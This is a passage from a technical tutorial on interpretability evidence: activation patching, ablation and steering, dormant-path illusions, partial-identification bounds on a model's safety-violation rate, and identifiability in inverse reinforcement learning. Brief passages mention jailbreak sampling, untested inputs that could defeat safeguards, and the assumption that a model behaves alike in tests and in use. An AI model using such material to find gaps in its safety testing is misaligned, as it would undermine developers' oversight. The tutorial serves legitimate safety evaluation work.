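
This method could save a lot of work by letting an analyst study a small model and apply the findings to a large one that shares its interpretation. But it doesn't remove the ambiguity. To make the variants, Sun and Toneva have to know which parts of a model don't matter, and for the language models they took this from the published circuits. If another circuit fits equally well, some of the altered parts may matter. The measure of resemblance again assumes linearity. And if two explanations fit the small model, showing that the large model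 shares its interpretation leaves the analyst with the same two explanations for both.

### The position in late 2026

By late 2026, researchers had largely stopped treating access to activations as a complete answer, but they had not agreed on what to add. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in November, treats pragmatic interpretability and the pursuit of a complete mechanistic account as separate research programmes with different goals, and lists the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems.

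Researchers still have no general theory of which interventions and restrictions are enough to identify an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes developing one and argues that neural networks are unusually good subjects for it, because researchers can intervene on any part of a network and build random versions for comparison, neither of which neuroscientists can do with a brain.

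*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, part of a series of experiments on choosing between circuits in toy networks, finds that counterfactual tests narrow the choice further than observation or intervention alone. Those tests still don't determine which connections between units belong to the circuit, and the post suggests studying the network's weights instead of its activations.

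## Using interventions on activations as instruments

Prompts are rough instruments because they often change a model's concepts and its decision rule together. Editing activations can be more precise. A researcher changes the activations that hold one concept, leaves the others alone, and measures how the output changes. If the edit affects the output only through that concept, the change in output shows how the decision rule uses the concept.

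Suppose an analyst thinks a layer stores a concept along one *direction*, v, which is a list of weights, one per unit, scaled to have length 1. The amount of the concept in the activations a is then the weighted sum v·a. Analysts commonly change this amount in three ways.

*Activation patching* copies the amount from another input. It is the interchange intervention from the previous section, applied to one direction:

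a_new = a_base + (v·a_source − v·a_base) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the method with landmarks. If activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" make a model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", the part that the analyst patched seems to matter for recalling locations. (An analyst can also patch a whole component instead of one direction.)

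*Ablation* removes the amount, by setting it to zero or to its average:

a_new = a − (v·a) v

*Steering* adds a chosen amount, α:

a_new = a + αv

Analysts often build a steering vector by averaging the activations on prompts that show some behaviour and subtracting the average on prompts that don't.

Of the conditions for an instrument, independent assignment comes free, because the experimenter can run each input with and without the edit. The analyst still has to argue for three things:

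- The edit changes the intended concept.
- It changes nothing else that affects the output.
- It leaves the network in a state that it could reach by itself. Otherwise the response may reveal only how the network behaves in states that never occur.

### A steering vector with a side effect

Take a made-up model whose tendency to refuse a request is

y = 2h + b

where h is how harmful the request seems to the model and b is how blunt the wording seems. The analyst wants to know the weight on h and doesn't know that bluntness matters.

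The analyst builds a steering vector from harmful and harmless prompts. The harmful prompts are also blunter, so the vector raises harmfulness h by 1 and bluntness b by 0.6. The refusal score rises by 2 + 0.6 = 2.6. Dividing by the change in h gives an estimated weight of 2.6, which is 30% above the true weight of 2.

| Vector | Change in h | Direct effect through b | Change in refusal score | Estimated weight on h |
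|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| First, at double strength | 2 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Second | 1 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Doubling the strength also doubles the side effect, so it doesn't reveal the error. The second vector, which comes from prompts in which the harmful requests were the more polite ones, gives an estimate of 1.6. If the rule is linear, its weight can't be both 2.6 and 1.6, so at least one of the vectors affects the output by another route.

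The disagreement doesn't show which vector is unsound. Agreement wouldn't have proved that both were sound either, because the third vector has the same proportion of side effect as the first and gives the same wrong answer. Economists who compare several instruments face the same limitation. Two vectors built from the same prompts by different methods are likely to share their side effects, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are sound.

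If the analyst identifies the side effect as bluntness, b, and can measure it, they can combine 40% of the first vector with 60% of the second to leave b unchanged. This mixture raises h by 1 and the score by 2, so the estimated weight on h is 2, which is correct.

A random vector of the same length is a common control, but it wouldn't have revealed this error, because the bluntness is part of the direction itself. The random vector would probably have changed neither h nor b by much, and the analyst would have concluded, correctly, that the direction matters.

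In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) added a "language" direction to the activations of a small Qwen model. This raised the share of Chinese characters in its output to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Srivastav also steered the model towards Chinese while it answered 200 multiple-choice questions.

| Condition | Reasoned in Chinese | Gave a valid answer | Answered correctly |
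|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Prompt asking for Chinese | 70.5% | 99% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98% | 87% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With moderate steering, the model got 92.5% of its valid answers right, so the vector mostly harmed the format of the answers rather than the reasoning. The prompt also lowered accuracy, which suggests part of the loss comes from writing in Chinese rather than from a side effect of the vector. With strong steering, a score based only on language would be perfect even though the model had stopped answering the questions.

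### Patching through a dormant path

A patch can also produce exactly the right output by a route that the network never normally uses. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that copies its input, x, to its output. Its three internal units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The third unit carries the signal. The first holds a copy of x but is *causally disconnected*, meaning that nothing later uses it. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it could change the output but always holds 0.

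Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. Patching along the direction that weights the first two units equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2, adds 2 to each of them. This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has this effect because the first unit differs between the inputs and the second affects the output, although neither carries the signal in an ordinary run.

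| Direction | Can a probe read x from it? | Output after patching in 5 | Output after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | No | 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| First and second together | Yes | 5 | 0 |

The last two rows match on every test but differ in the states that the patches create. Patching the first two units together puts a 2 in the second unit, which otherwise always holds 0. Patching the third unit also creates a state that no input produces, since the first and third units normally match. This mismatch is harmless because no later computation uses the first unit.

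Even this distinction depends on treating the three units as the network's real parts. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the internal layer can swap the two directions. They think the distinction is less arbitrary in a language model, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the task of naming the recipient. They searched for a direction that carries the order of the names, both in an *MLP* (a block of units within a layer) and in the *residual stream* (the running total to which each block adds its output). The MLP's 3,072 activations reach the rest of the model only through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions are disconnected.

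The middle column below shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. Above 100%, the average preference reverses.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
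| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that can't affect anything by itself eliminated most of the direction's effect. Patching the whole MLP with the activations it produces on the other input made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. It is less exposed to the problem because everything earlier layers contribute at that position has to pass through the residual stream. No direction there is strictly disconnected from all later components, so the researchers counted a direction as disconnected if it didn't affect three attention heads that earlier work had linked to the task.

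A search for a direction can succeed even in a component that has learned nothing. Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original direction.

### Whether this is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues rejected that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regarded such directions as facts about how networks represent information, and argued that the test for illusions also rejects directions that everyone accepts.

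Their example is the third unit of the copying network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because changes to the second and third units in those proportions cancel in the output. Patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect is left.

That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues expected the discrepancy to grow if they rescaled the remainder to length 1, as the patching formula requires, but the patch then gives the full effect of 5. However, the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, more than the third unit does. Only one direction in this layer affects the output, and removing the disconnected part of any other direction leaves that one. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in the network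 that was meant to explain the problem. It may still be informative in a real MLP, where many directions affect the output.

Wu and colleagues also doubted that the GPT-2 result was large enough to matter, since the patch changed only 4.2% of answers. Lowering the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25% would remove about half the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, pointing out that several components often contribute to the same signal and that three patches of this size would be enough to change the answer.

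The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues patched single facts in a larger GPT-2 model. They fitted each direction to one pair of facts, so each one could have ended up only returning the source's answer. But they tested their direction for the name task on new names, places and sentence patterns.

The patch on the MLP has an effect that the MLP's own activations don't have, so it can't be used as an instrument to estimate how the model normally decides, whether or not "illusion" is the right word for it. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) builds cases in which it is clear which interventions work through the wrong mechanism, then scores detectors on them.

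### States the network never reaches

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention move activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, as when it affects only directions that the network doesn't use, or "pernicious", as when it activates a hidden pathway.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, automatically measures how far a patched activation lies from the average of ordinary ones. It measures this distance in standard deviations, allowing for correlations between dimensions, and by default flags distances above 2. That threshold suits a single dimension, but with 768 normally distributed dimensions, an ordinary activation lies about 28 standard deviations from the average. An analyst should therefore compare the distances of patched activations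 with those of ordinary activations not used to estimate the average.

The library labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. But patching a concept that the model uses can also have a large effect, so the label is only a reason to investigate.

### Changing a state or pushing the output

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't rely on distances. If an edit really changes a concept, later steps should use the new value the same way they would have used the old one.

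In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers edited the activations at the token reporting this bit so that they represented the opposite value, but left the text unchanged. They then checked what the model wrote after the next move.

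In two versions of the task, the model's next bit followed from the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits of the same kind in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's output usually changed to match. A side effect that pushed the output towards one answer couldn't explain this change, because the correct answer depends on the next move, which isn't part of the edit.

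They then asked whether ordinary steering works in the same way. They gave models ten worked examples of a task, followed by a question. Qwen had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama had to translate English into Spanish. They also made a scrambled version of each prompt, in which the answers no longer matched their questions. They built the steering vector from the average outputs of a few attention heads on the unscrambled prompts.

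Shih and colleagues intervened on the scrambled prompts in five ways, always at the last token. They scored each intervention by how much it shifted the model towards the right answer, divided by the shift from the first intervention.

| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Patch in activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and all later layers | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Patch them in at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
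| 3. Add the steering vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| 4. Add it at the size of the natural change between the two prompts | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| 5. Add a different vector as long as the steering vector: | | |
| – the natural change for that prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| – the average natural change on other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| – the other task's steering vector | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| – a random vector | 0.175 | −0.316 |

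The steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the natural length, they had almost no effect, so a natural amount of change in this direction explains very little of what the correct prompt does. This doesn't show that the vectors work differently at large sizes, since an effect proportional to length would also have shrunk to about 0.007 in Qwen and 0.03 in Llama, which is within the margin of error.

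The second intervention shows that the model's own activation at that one point is not enough to restore the task. The information could be elsewhere, because the earlier tokens still come from the scrambled prompt and later layers can read them again.

In Qwen, the other task's vector worked at least as well as the intended one, so successful steering is weak evidence for a concept of past tense. Llama responded only to the intended vector. That is better evidence, but a selective vector can still have a side effect, as the bluntness example showed.

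Two further tests count against the idea that steering sets up a task state that later layers use. When the researchers subtracted the vector a few layers after adding it, the task-specific effect vanished. Much of the effect survived only if they subtracted the vector late in the network. When they reassigned the labels that stood for right and wrong answers, the unsteered models mostly followed the new assignment, but the vector's effect did not.

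Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer for each model because steering worked well there, so their results don't show how often steering fails these tests. They do show that successful steering can be misleading. In the state-tracking model, a steering vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. Yet at most 13% of the vector's squared length lay within the directions the researchers had identified as holding the bit.

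The vector's direction isn't unique either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that adding a disconnected direction to a steering vector leaves its effect unchanged, at least for small edits. They also used two methods to build vectors for traits such as formality. The two vectors for each trait pointed in quite different directions, sometimes partly opposite ones, but the steered texts differed little. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems that the vectors have the same effect, because the texts would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

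### What a probe leaves out

As with the waterbird classifiers, finding information with a probe is poor evidence that the decision rule uses it. The first unit of the copying network is the extreme case, since a probe can read x from it perfectly but the output never depends on that unit.

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) found a related gap in language models in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. They built steering vectors for behaviours such as refusing or using emoji from activations taken at different places. Vectors from the last token of a prompt, just before the model would begin the behaviour, succeeded 48% of the time on average. Vectors averaged over answers succeeded only 20% of the time, even though those answers already displayed the behaviour.

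Ablation also tests whether the model uses a direction. If removing the direction changes the output and has no side effects, later layers were using the information in it. Srivastav removed the language direction from the Qwen model while it was writing Chinese. Without any edit, 89% of the characters were Chinese. Removing the direction in early and middle layers barely changed this, but removing it in the last layer cut the share to 17.6%.

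The early result doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the language information in those layers, because later layers may recover the language from other directions. The late result shows that the output depends on this direction, but not that any earlier reasoning depended on it, because the last layer's activations lead almost directly to the choice of words.

The replacement value matters too. If a model stores "harmless" as −1 and "harmful" as 1, setting the value along that direction to its average of 0 creates a state that may never otherwise occur. Copying the value from a randomly chosen input avoids this, although the copied value may still be inconsistent with the other activations.

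### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence for one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher one.

| Level | Example | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | These activations predict refusal | A probe | Whether they affect refusal |
| Intervention | Changing these activations changes how often the model refuses | Patching, ablation or steering on a set of prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new kinds of prompt |
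| Counterfactual | On this prompt, the model would have refused if these activations had been different | The same prompt with and without the change, everything else held fixed | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

An analyst can verify a counterfactual claim about a precisely described edit by rerunning the same prompt on the same network with only that edit. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which is too pessimistic for such edits but a fair warning about counterfactuals that mention concepts. For example, verifying "The model would have refused if it had recognised the harm" also requires evidence that the edit changes the recognition of harm and nothing else.

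A patch that causes refusals shows that changing those activations is sufficient to cause refusals, but not that it is necessary. Similarly, a developer can use a successful steering vector to control a model, but needs more evidence to call it the model's concept of honesty or harm.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the method supported. Language models rated the claims, and the share ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. The result also depends on how common verbs are interpreted. Joshi and colleagues put "encodes" at the highest level in their coding rules, but treat it as a claim of association in their checklist for other researchers.

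### A procedure for checking an intervention

Suppose an analyst has found a direction that seems to represent harm, and wants to claim that the model refuses requests because it represents them as harmful. These checks go roughly from least to most demanding.

1. Test the direction on prompts with different topics and wording from those used to find it. If it fails, it may represent something about the original prompts.
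2. Check that the edit changes perceived harm, using something other than refusals. For example, the model's ranking of requests by danger should change as well.
3. Measure what should stay the same, such as perceived bluntness, the language of the answer and accuracy on unrelated questions.
4. Repeat the edit with a vector built from prompts that have different incidental features, and with vectors of the same length built for other purposes. The first should give a similar estimate, and the others should have little effect.
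5. Compare the size of the edit with the natural difference between harmful and harmless requests, and repeat it at that size.
6. Patch the whole component with activations from a harmful request. If only the chosen direction works, suspect a dormant path.
7. Ablate the direction, using values from other requests. If refusals continue, look for a backup before concluding that the model doesn't use the direction.
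8. Change what the model should do with the concept. Tell it to answer harmful requests with one code word and harmless ones with another, then swap the words. If the edit changes perceived harm, its effect on the answer should swap too.

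## Computing what remains undetermined

When several explanations still fit the evidence after all these checks, an analyst can report the full range of possible answers and the assumptions that produce it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends starting with what can be concluded from the data alone, then adding assumptions, beginning with the most credible, and showing how far each one narrows the range.

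### Starting with the data

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a language model breaks its safety rules in use. Tests cover 95% of the inputs that users send, in the proportions in which users send them, and the model breaks the rules on 0.1% of these. Nobody has tested the other 5%, which might include rare languages or very long conversations. If r is the violation rate on the untested inputs, the overall rate is

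0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × r = 0.095% + 0.05r

Since r could be anything from 0 to 100%, the overall rate lies between 0.095% and 5.095%. Manski derived this kind of bound for surveys in which some answers are missing. The width of the interval always equals the missing share, here 5 percentage points.

Another million tests of the covered inputs would measure the 0.1% more precisely but leave the width at 5 points. Even if retraining eliminated every violation on those inputs, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5%. Testing new kinds of input until coverage reached 99% would reduce the width to 1 point.

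If the developer knows only that coverage is between 90% and 97%, the upper bound has to use 90%, which gives 10.09%. The calculation assumes that the model treats an input the same way in a test as in use.

### Adding assumptions

Each assumption in this table includes the ones above it.

| Assumption about the untested inputs | Overall violation rate | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.095% to 5.095% | Nothing |
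| The violation rate is at most 10% | 0.095% to 0.595% | A kind of input that usually defeats the safeguards |
| It is at most ten times the tested rate | 0.095% to 0.145% | Safety training that carries over poorly to a rare language |
| It is also at least the tested rate | 0.1% to 0.145% | Untested inputs that are mostly harmless |
| It equals the tested rate | 0.1% | Any systematic difference between tested and untested inputs |

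Stronger assumptions in this table give sharper conclusions that deserve less confidence, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." The developer still has to argue for the limit of ten, because the law doesn't establish how credible a particular assumption is. One good argument would be that, when the developer extended the tests for earlier models, the rate on newly covered inputs never exceeded six times the old rate.

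Developers can also report how wrong an assumption would have to be to change their decision. If this developer will release the model only when the overall rate is below 0.5%, the rate on untested inputs must be below 8.1%, which is 81 times the tested rate. A reader who doubts that the untested rate is at most ten times the tested rate may still accept that it is less than 81 times as high.

The assumption in the last row is common. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of failures in deployment by multiplying the failure rate in tests by the number of queries. In our example, this would give 10,000 violations for 10 million queries, but without the assumption the number could range from 9,500 to 509,500. The paper's failure rates come from 9,000 answers per model to the same 90 prompts, so they provide little evidence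 about other prompts.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that a model that seems safe on a prompt may still have a small chance of giving a harmful answer, which would happen in practice if enough people used the model. The paper gives an efficient way to estimate these small chances for a fixed set of prompts, but leaves for future work how often they arise across the prompts that people actually send.

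Assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes can also narrow the range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) generalises Manski's bounds to cases that the data never include, and uses this assumption, called *smoothness*, to tighten them. For example, a developer might assume that the violation rate in an untested language is close to the rate in related languages. That assumption would fail if a particular phrase in the untested language switched off the model's safeguards.

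### Sampling error is separate

The ranges so far treat the 0.1% as exact. If it comes from 100 violations in 100,000 tests, the standard error is 0.01 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the covered inputs runs from 0.08% to 0.12%. The table adds this sampling error to the identified set.

| Assumption about the untested inputs | Identified set | With sampling error, 100,000 tests | With sampling error, 10 million tests |
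|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.095% to 5.095% | 0.076% to 5.114% | 0.093% to 5.097% |
| At most ten times the tested rate | 0.095% to 0.145% | 0.076% to 0.173% | 0.093% to 0.148% |
| Equal to the tested rate | 0.1% | 0.080% to 0.120% | 0.098% to 0.102% |

With no assumption, running a hundred times as many tests barely narrows the interval. Assuming equal rates, all of the width comes from sampling error. With the limit of ten, about half of it does after 100,000 tests. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, suggests reporting an estimate of the identified set alongside the confidence interval, so that readers can see how much of the width comes from sampling error.

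The analyst also has to decide whether a 95% interval should cover the whole identified set or only the true value. The intervals in the table should contain the whole set in 95% of repeated experiments. Guido Imbens and Manski pointed out in 2004 that readers usually care about the true value, which can't be near both ends of a wide set. To contain the true value 95% of the time, the interval needs to extend only 1.64 standard errors, rather than 1.96, beyond each end of the set. Molinari warns that this shortcut can fail when the set is narrow compared with the sampling error, and that policymakers who want a robust decision may prefer an interval that covers the whole set.

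Bounds are hard to interpret if readers can't tell what produced them. *Lumos* (2025) reports a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a model's answer is safe, using 50 sampled jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) for each prompt. For one prompt, the bounds for a small Llama model are 4% and 95%. Before acting on these bounds, a developer would want to know how much sampling 5,000 jailbreaks would narrow them.

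### Whether wide bounds are useful

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) observes that worst-case bounds are often uninteresting in practice. Bounds on a treatment's effect, for instance, often include zero. The statistician William Cochran considered such bounds for surveys with missing answers but abandoned them because they were too conservative.

This is a good reason not to stop at the first row of the table, which Manski treats only as a starting point. But reporting 0.1% instead of the range doesn't strengthen the evidence. The wide range also shows the developer that the next test should cover the untested 5%.

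A developer can also choose between models without knowing the new model's exact violation rate. Suppose the developer could keep using an older model, which tests cover completely and which breaks the rules 3% of the time. The new model could be better by up to 2.905 percentage points or worse by up to 2.095. A developer who considers only the worst case would keep the older model, because its 3% rate is lower than the new model's worst case of 5.095%. Manski favours *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option with the smallest possible shortfall from the best available choice in the worst case. The developer would then choose the new model, because it could be worse than the older one by at most 2.095 points, while the older one could be worse by up to 2.905. Both calculations treat every violation as equally harmful, so they would change if the untested inputs included the most dangerous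 requests.

### Combining several instruments

Several instruments can together narrow a range even if none identifies a single value. In an example from Manski, an analyst estimates the survival rate under a treatment from incomplete data on three clinicians' patients. The data imply a rate of 40% to 70% for the first clinician's patients, 20% to 60% for the second's and 50% to 100% for the third's. If the true rate is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. The second and third ranges are enough to give this result, even though the first is the narrowest.

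The same method works for the silent medical agent. Lowering the stated threshold for asking questions showed that its estimate of its own chance of error was at least 25%. Suppose the evaluator now gives it a similar threshold for referring patients to a specialist, and it begins referring them when the threshold falls below 40%. If the agent is not too reluctant to refer patients, its estimate is at most 40%. Together, these results put the estimate between 25% and 40%, provided that it is the same in both tasks.

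If the agent had begun referring patients only below 15%, its estimate would have to be at least 25% and at most 15%, which is impossible. When the intersection is empty like this, at least one assumption is false, unless sampling error explains the conflict. For example, the agent might form different estimates in the two tasks, or it might be reluctant to refer patients.

*Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) proposes relaxing the assumption until the set is no longer empty. The smallest such relaxation is the *falsification point*. If the evaluator allows the agent's estimate to differ between tasks, the difference must be at least 10 percentage points, with an estimate of 25% in one task and 15% in the other. Enough relaxation always produces a nonempty set, because bounds that use no assumptions are never empty.

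A very narrow intersection could mean that the evidence is precise, but it could also mean that the assumptions nearly contradict each other. For example, if the agent had begun referring patients just below 26%, the range would be 25% to 26%.

### Claims that hold in every surviving structure

An analyst can also compute the set of whole structures that fit the evidence. A claim is established if it is true in every structure in the set, refuted if false in all of them, and undetermined otherwise. The analyst may therefore be able to establish a claim without knowing which structure is the real one.

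For the treatment agents, the evidence established that km = 4, where k is the factor by which the agent exaggerates the odds of illness and m is how many times worse it considers a missed illness than an unnecessary treatment. In every structure consistent with this evidence, the agent treats a patient whose true probability of illness is 0.3, but the structures differ in whether the agent exaggerates the risk.

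The analyst should report k and m together, because every combination that fits the evidence implies that the agent exaggerates the risk, considers a miss worse than a false alarm, or both. Reporting them separately would make the evidence look worthless, since each could be any positive number on its own.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) applies this reasoning to goals. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward from its policy. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward fits any policy if the planner is unrestricted. Skalse and Abate instead assume a particular planner and work out which rewards still fit. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result for it.

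### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

In their setting, an agent moves between states by choosing actions. Its reward for a step can depend on the state it leaves, the action it takes and the state it reaches. A reward t steps later counts for γᵗ times its value, where γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1.

An analyst can change the reward in two ways without affecting how the agent ranks its policies:

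- *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Whatever the agent gains by entering a state, it loses on leaving, after discounting. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount.
- *Redistribution* changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, a reward of 4 for each is equivalent to 8 for one and 0 for the other.

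Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also preserves the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

How much an analyst can learn depends on how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total discounted reward from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. The higher β is, the more often the agent picks the best action. An *entropy-maximising* agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

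| Agent | Changes to the reward that leave its behaviour the same | What the surviving rewards agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, with known β | Potential shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Entropy-maximising, with a known bonus | Potential shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Optimal, and takes every best action at least sometimes | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state | Which policies are best |
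| Optimal, but may never take some of the best actions | These and others | That the observed policy is one of the best |

Noisy agents reveal more about their reward than optimal agents do, because the frequency of their mistakes shows how much worse the other actions are. An optimal agent shows only which actions are best. If it might also leave out some of the best actions, its reward could even be zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under that reward.

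For the first three kinds of agent, someone who wants the best policy can therefore use any surviving reward without knowing which is the true one. But this guarantee applies only in the environment where the analyst observed the agent.

### When the environment changes

Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that can go straight to its destination or stop somewhere on the way. The table shows made-up rewards for this example. Applying potential shaping to the original reward, with Φ = 100 at the stop and a discount factor of 0.9, gives the rival reward.

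| | Direct route | To the stop | From the stop | Value of stopping, γ = 0.9 | Value of stopping, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 5 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Rival reward | 5 | 90 | −90 | 9 | 4.5 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, stopping is worth 9 and the direct route 5 under both rewards, so they produce the same behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.95, stopping is still better under the original reward, but the direct route is better under the rival.

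A change in how actions work can have the same effect. Skalse and Abate imagine a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so trying to go right is worth the same under either reward. If the grid is no longer slippery and the agent always moves straight, going right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

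They prove that these examples are typical. If the effects of actions change in even one state, some surviving rewards will have different optimal policies. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless the agent's actions never affect where it goes. In either case, some surviving rewards will give nearly opposite rankings of the policies.

These are worst-case results, and the rivals may need extreme values. In the route example, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 stops on the way 98.2% of the time, so an analyst can infer that stopping is worth 4 more than the direct route. If the discount factor rises to 0.95, the difference becomes 4 + 0.05b, where b is the reward for the step from the stop to the destination. The best route then changes only if b is below −80, or below −4,000 if the factor rises only to 0.901. An analyst who can justify a limit on how bad a single step can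 be may therefore keep the conclusion, as the developer did by limiting the violation rate on untested inputs. With an optimal agent, the analyst would know only that the difference is positive, so even a slightly negative b could change the best route.

Another remedy is to observe the agent in more than one environment. Skalse and Abate credit Haoyang Cao and colleagues with showing that this can reduce the ambiguity. The analyst keeps only the rewards consistent with the agent's behaviour in every environment. For example, an agent that goes right on both the slippery grid and the dry one can't have the reward that penalises moving straight right. This method works only if the agent's reward stays the same across environments.

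### When the analyst is wrong about the agent

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows how the agent plans. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine what happens when the analyst is wrong about this. They measure error on a scale from 0, where the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly, to 1, the largest possible error. The table combines these results with those of their longer paper, for an analyst who thinks the agent is Boltzmann-rational.

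| The analyst's mistake | Possible error in the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes the wrong β | None in the ranking of policies |
| The agent takes its best actions most often, but isn't otherwise Boltzmann-rational | The best policies are right, but the ranking of others may be wrong |
| Assumes a slightly wrong discount factor | At least 0.5 |
| Is slightly wrong about the effects of actions | At least 0.5 |
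| Observes the agent's policy slightly inaccurately | Close to 1 |

A wrong β is harmless because it only multiplies every inferred reward by the same number. A wrong discount factor, however, has much the same effect as a change of environment. If the analyst in the route example assumes 0.95 when the true factor is 0.9, rewards with b above 80 will fit the data but favour the wrong route.

The last row of the table matters because analysts usually estimate a policy from a limited number of observations. An agent that only slightly prefers left or right chooses almost randomly, so a tiny error in the observed frequencies can make the analyst infer the opposite preference. This mistake is much less likely when the agent has a clear preference. In the route example, recording 97% instead of 98.2% lowers the inferred difference only from 4 to about 3.5.

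Skalse and Abate prove that, under their definition, the assumption that an agent is optimal is not robust to any form of misspecification.

### Agents whose preferences change over time

People don't seem to discount future rewards by a constant factor at each step. *Hyperbolic* discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), fits behavioural data better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that this makes the ambiguity about the reward worse.

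In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the benefits that follow 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Only discounting by a constant factor avoids such reversals in every case.

A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. A *naive* one buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* one foresees that it would go home, so it never buys the membership. An analyst who sees someone go home without a membership must therefore know which kind of agent they are before inferring anything about how much they value exercise.

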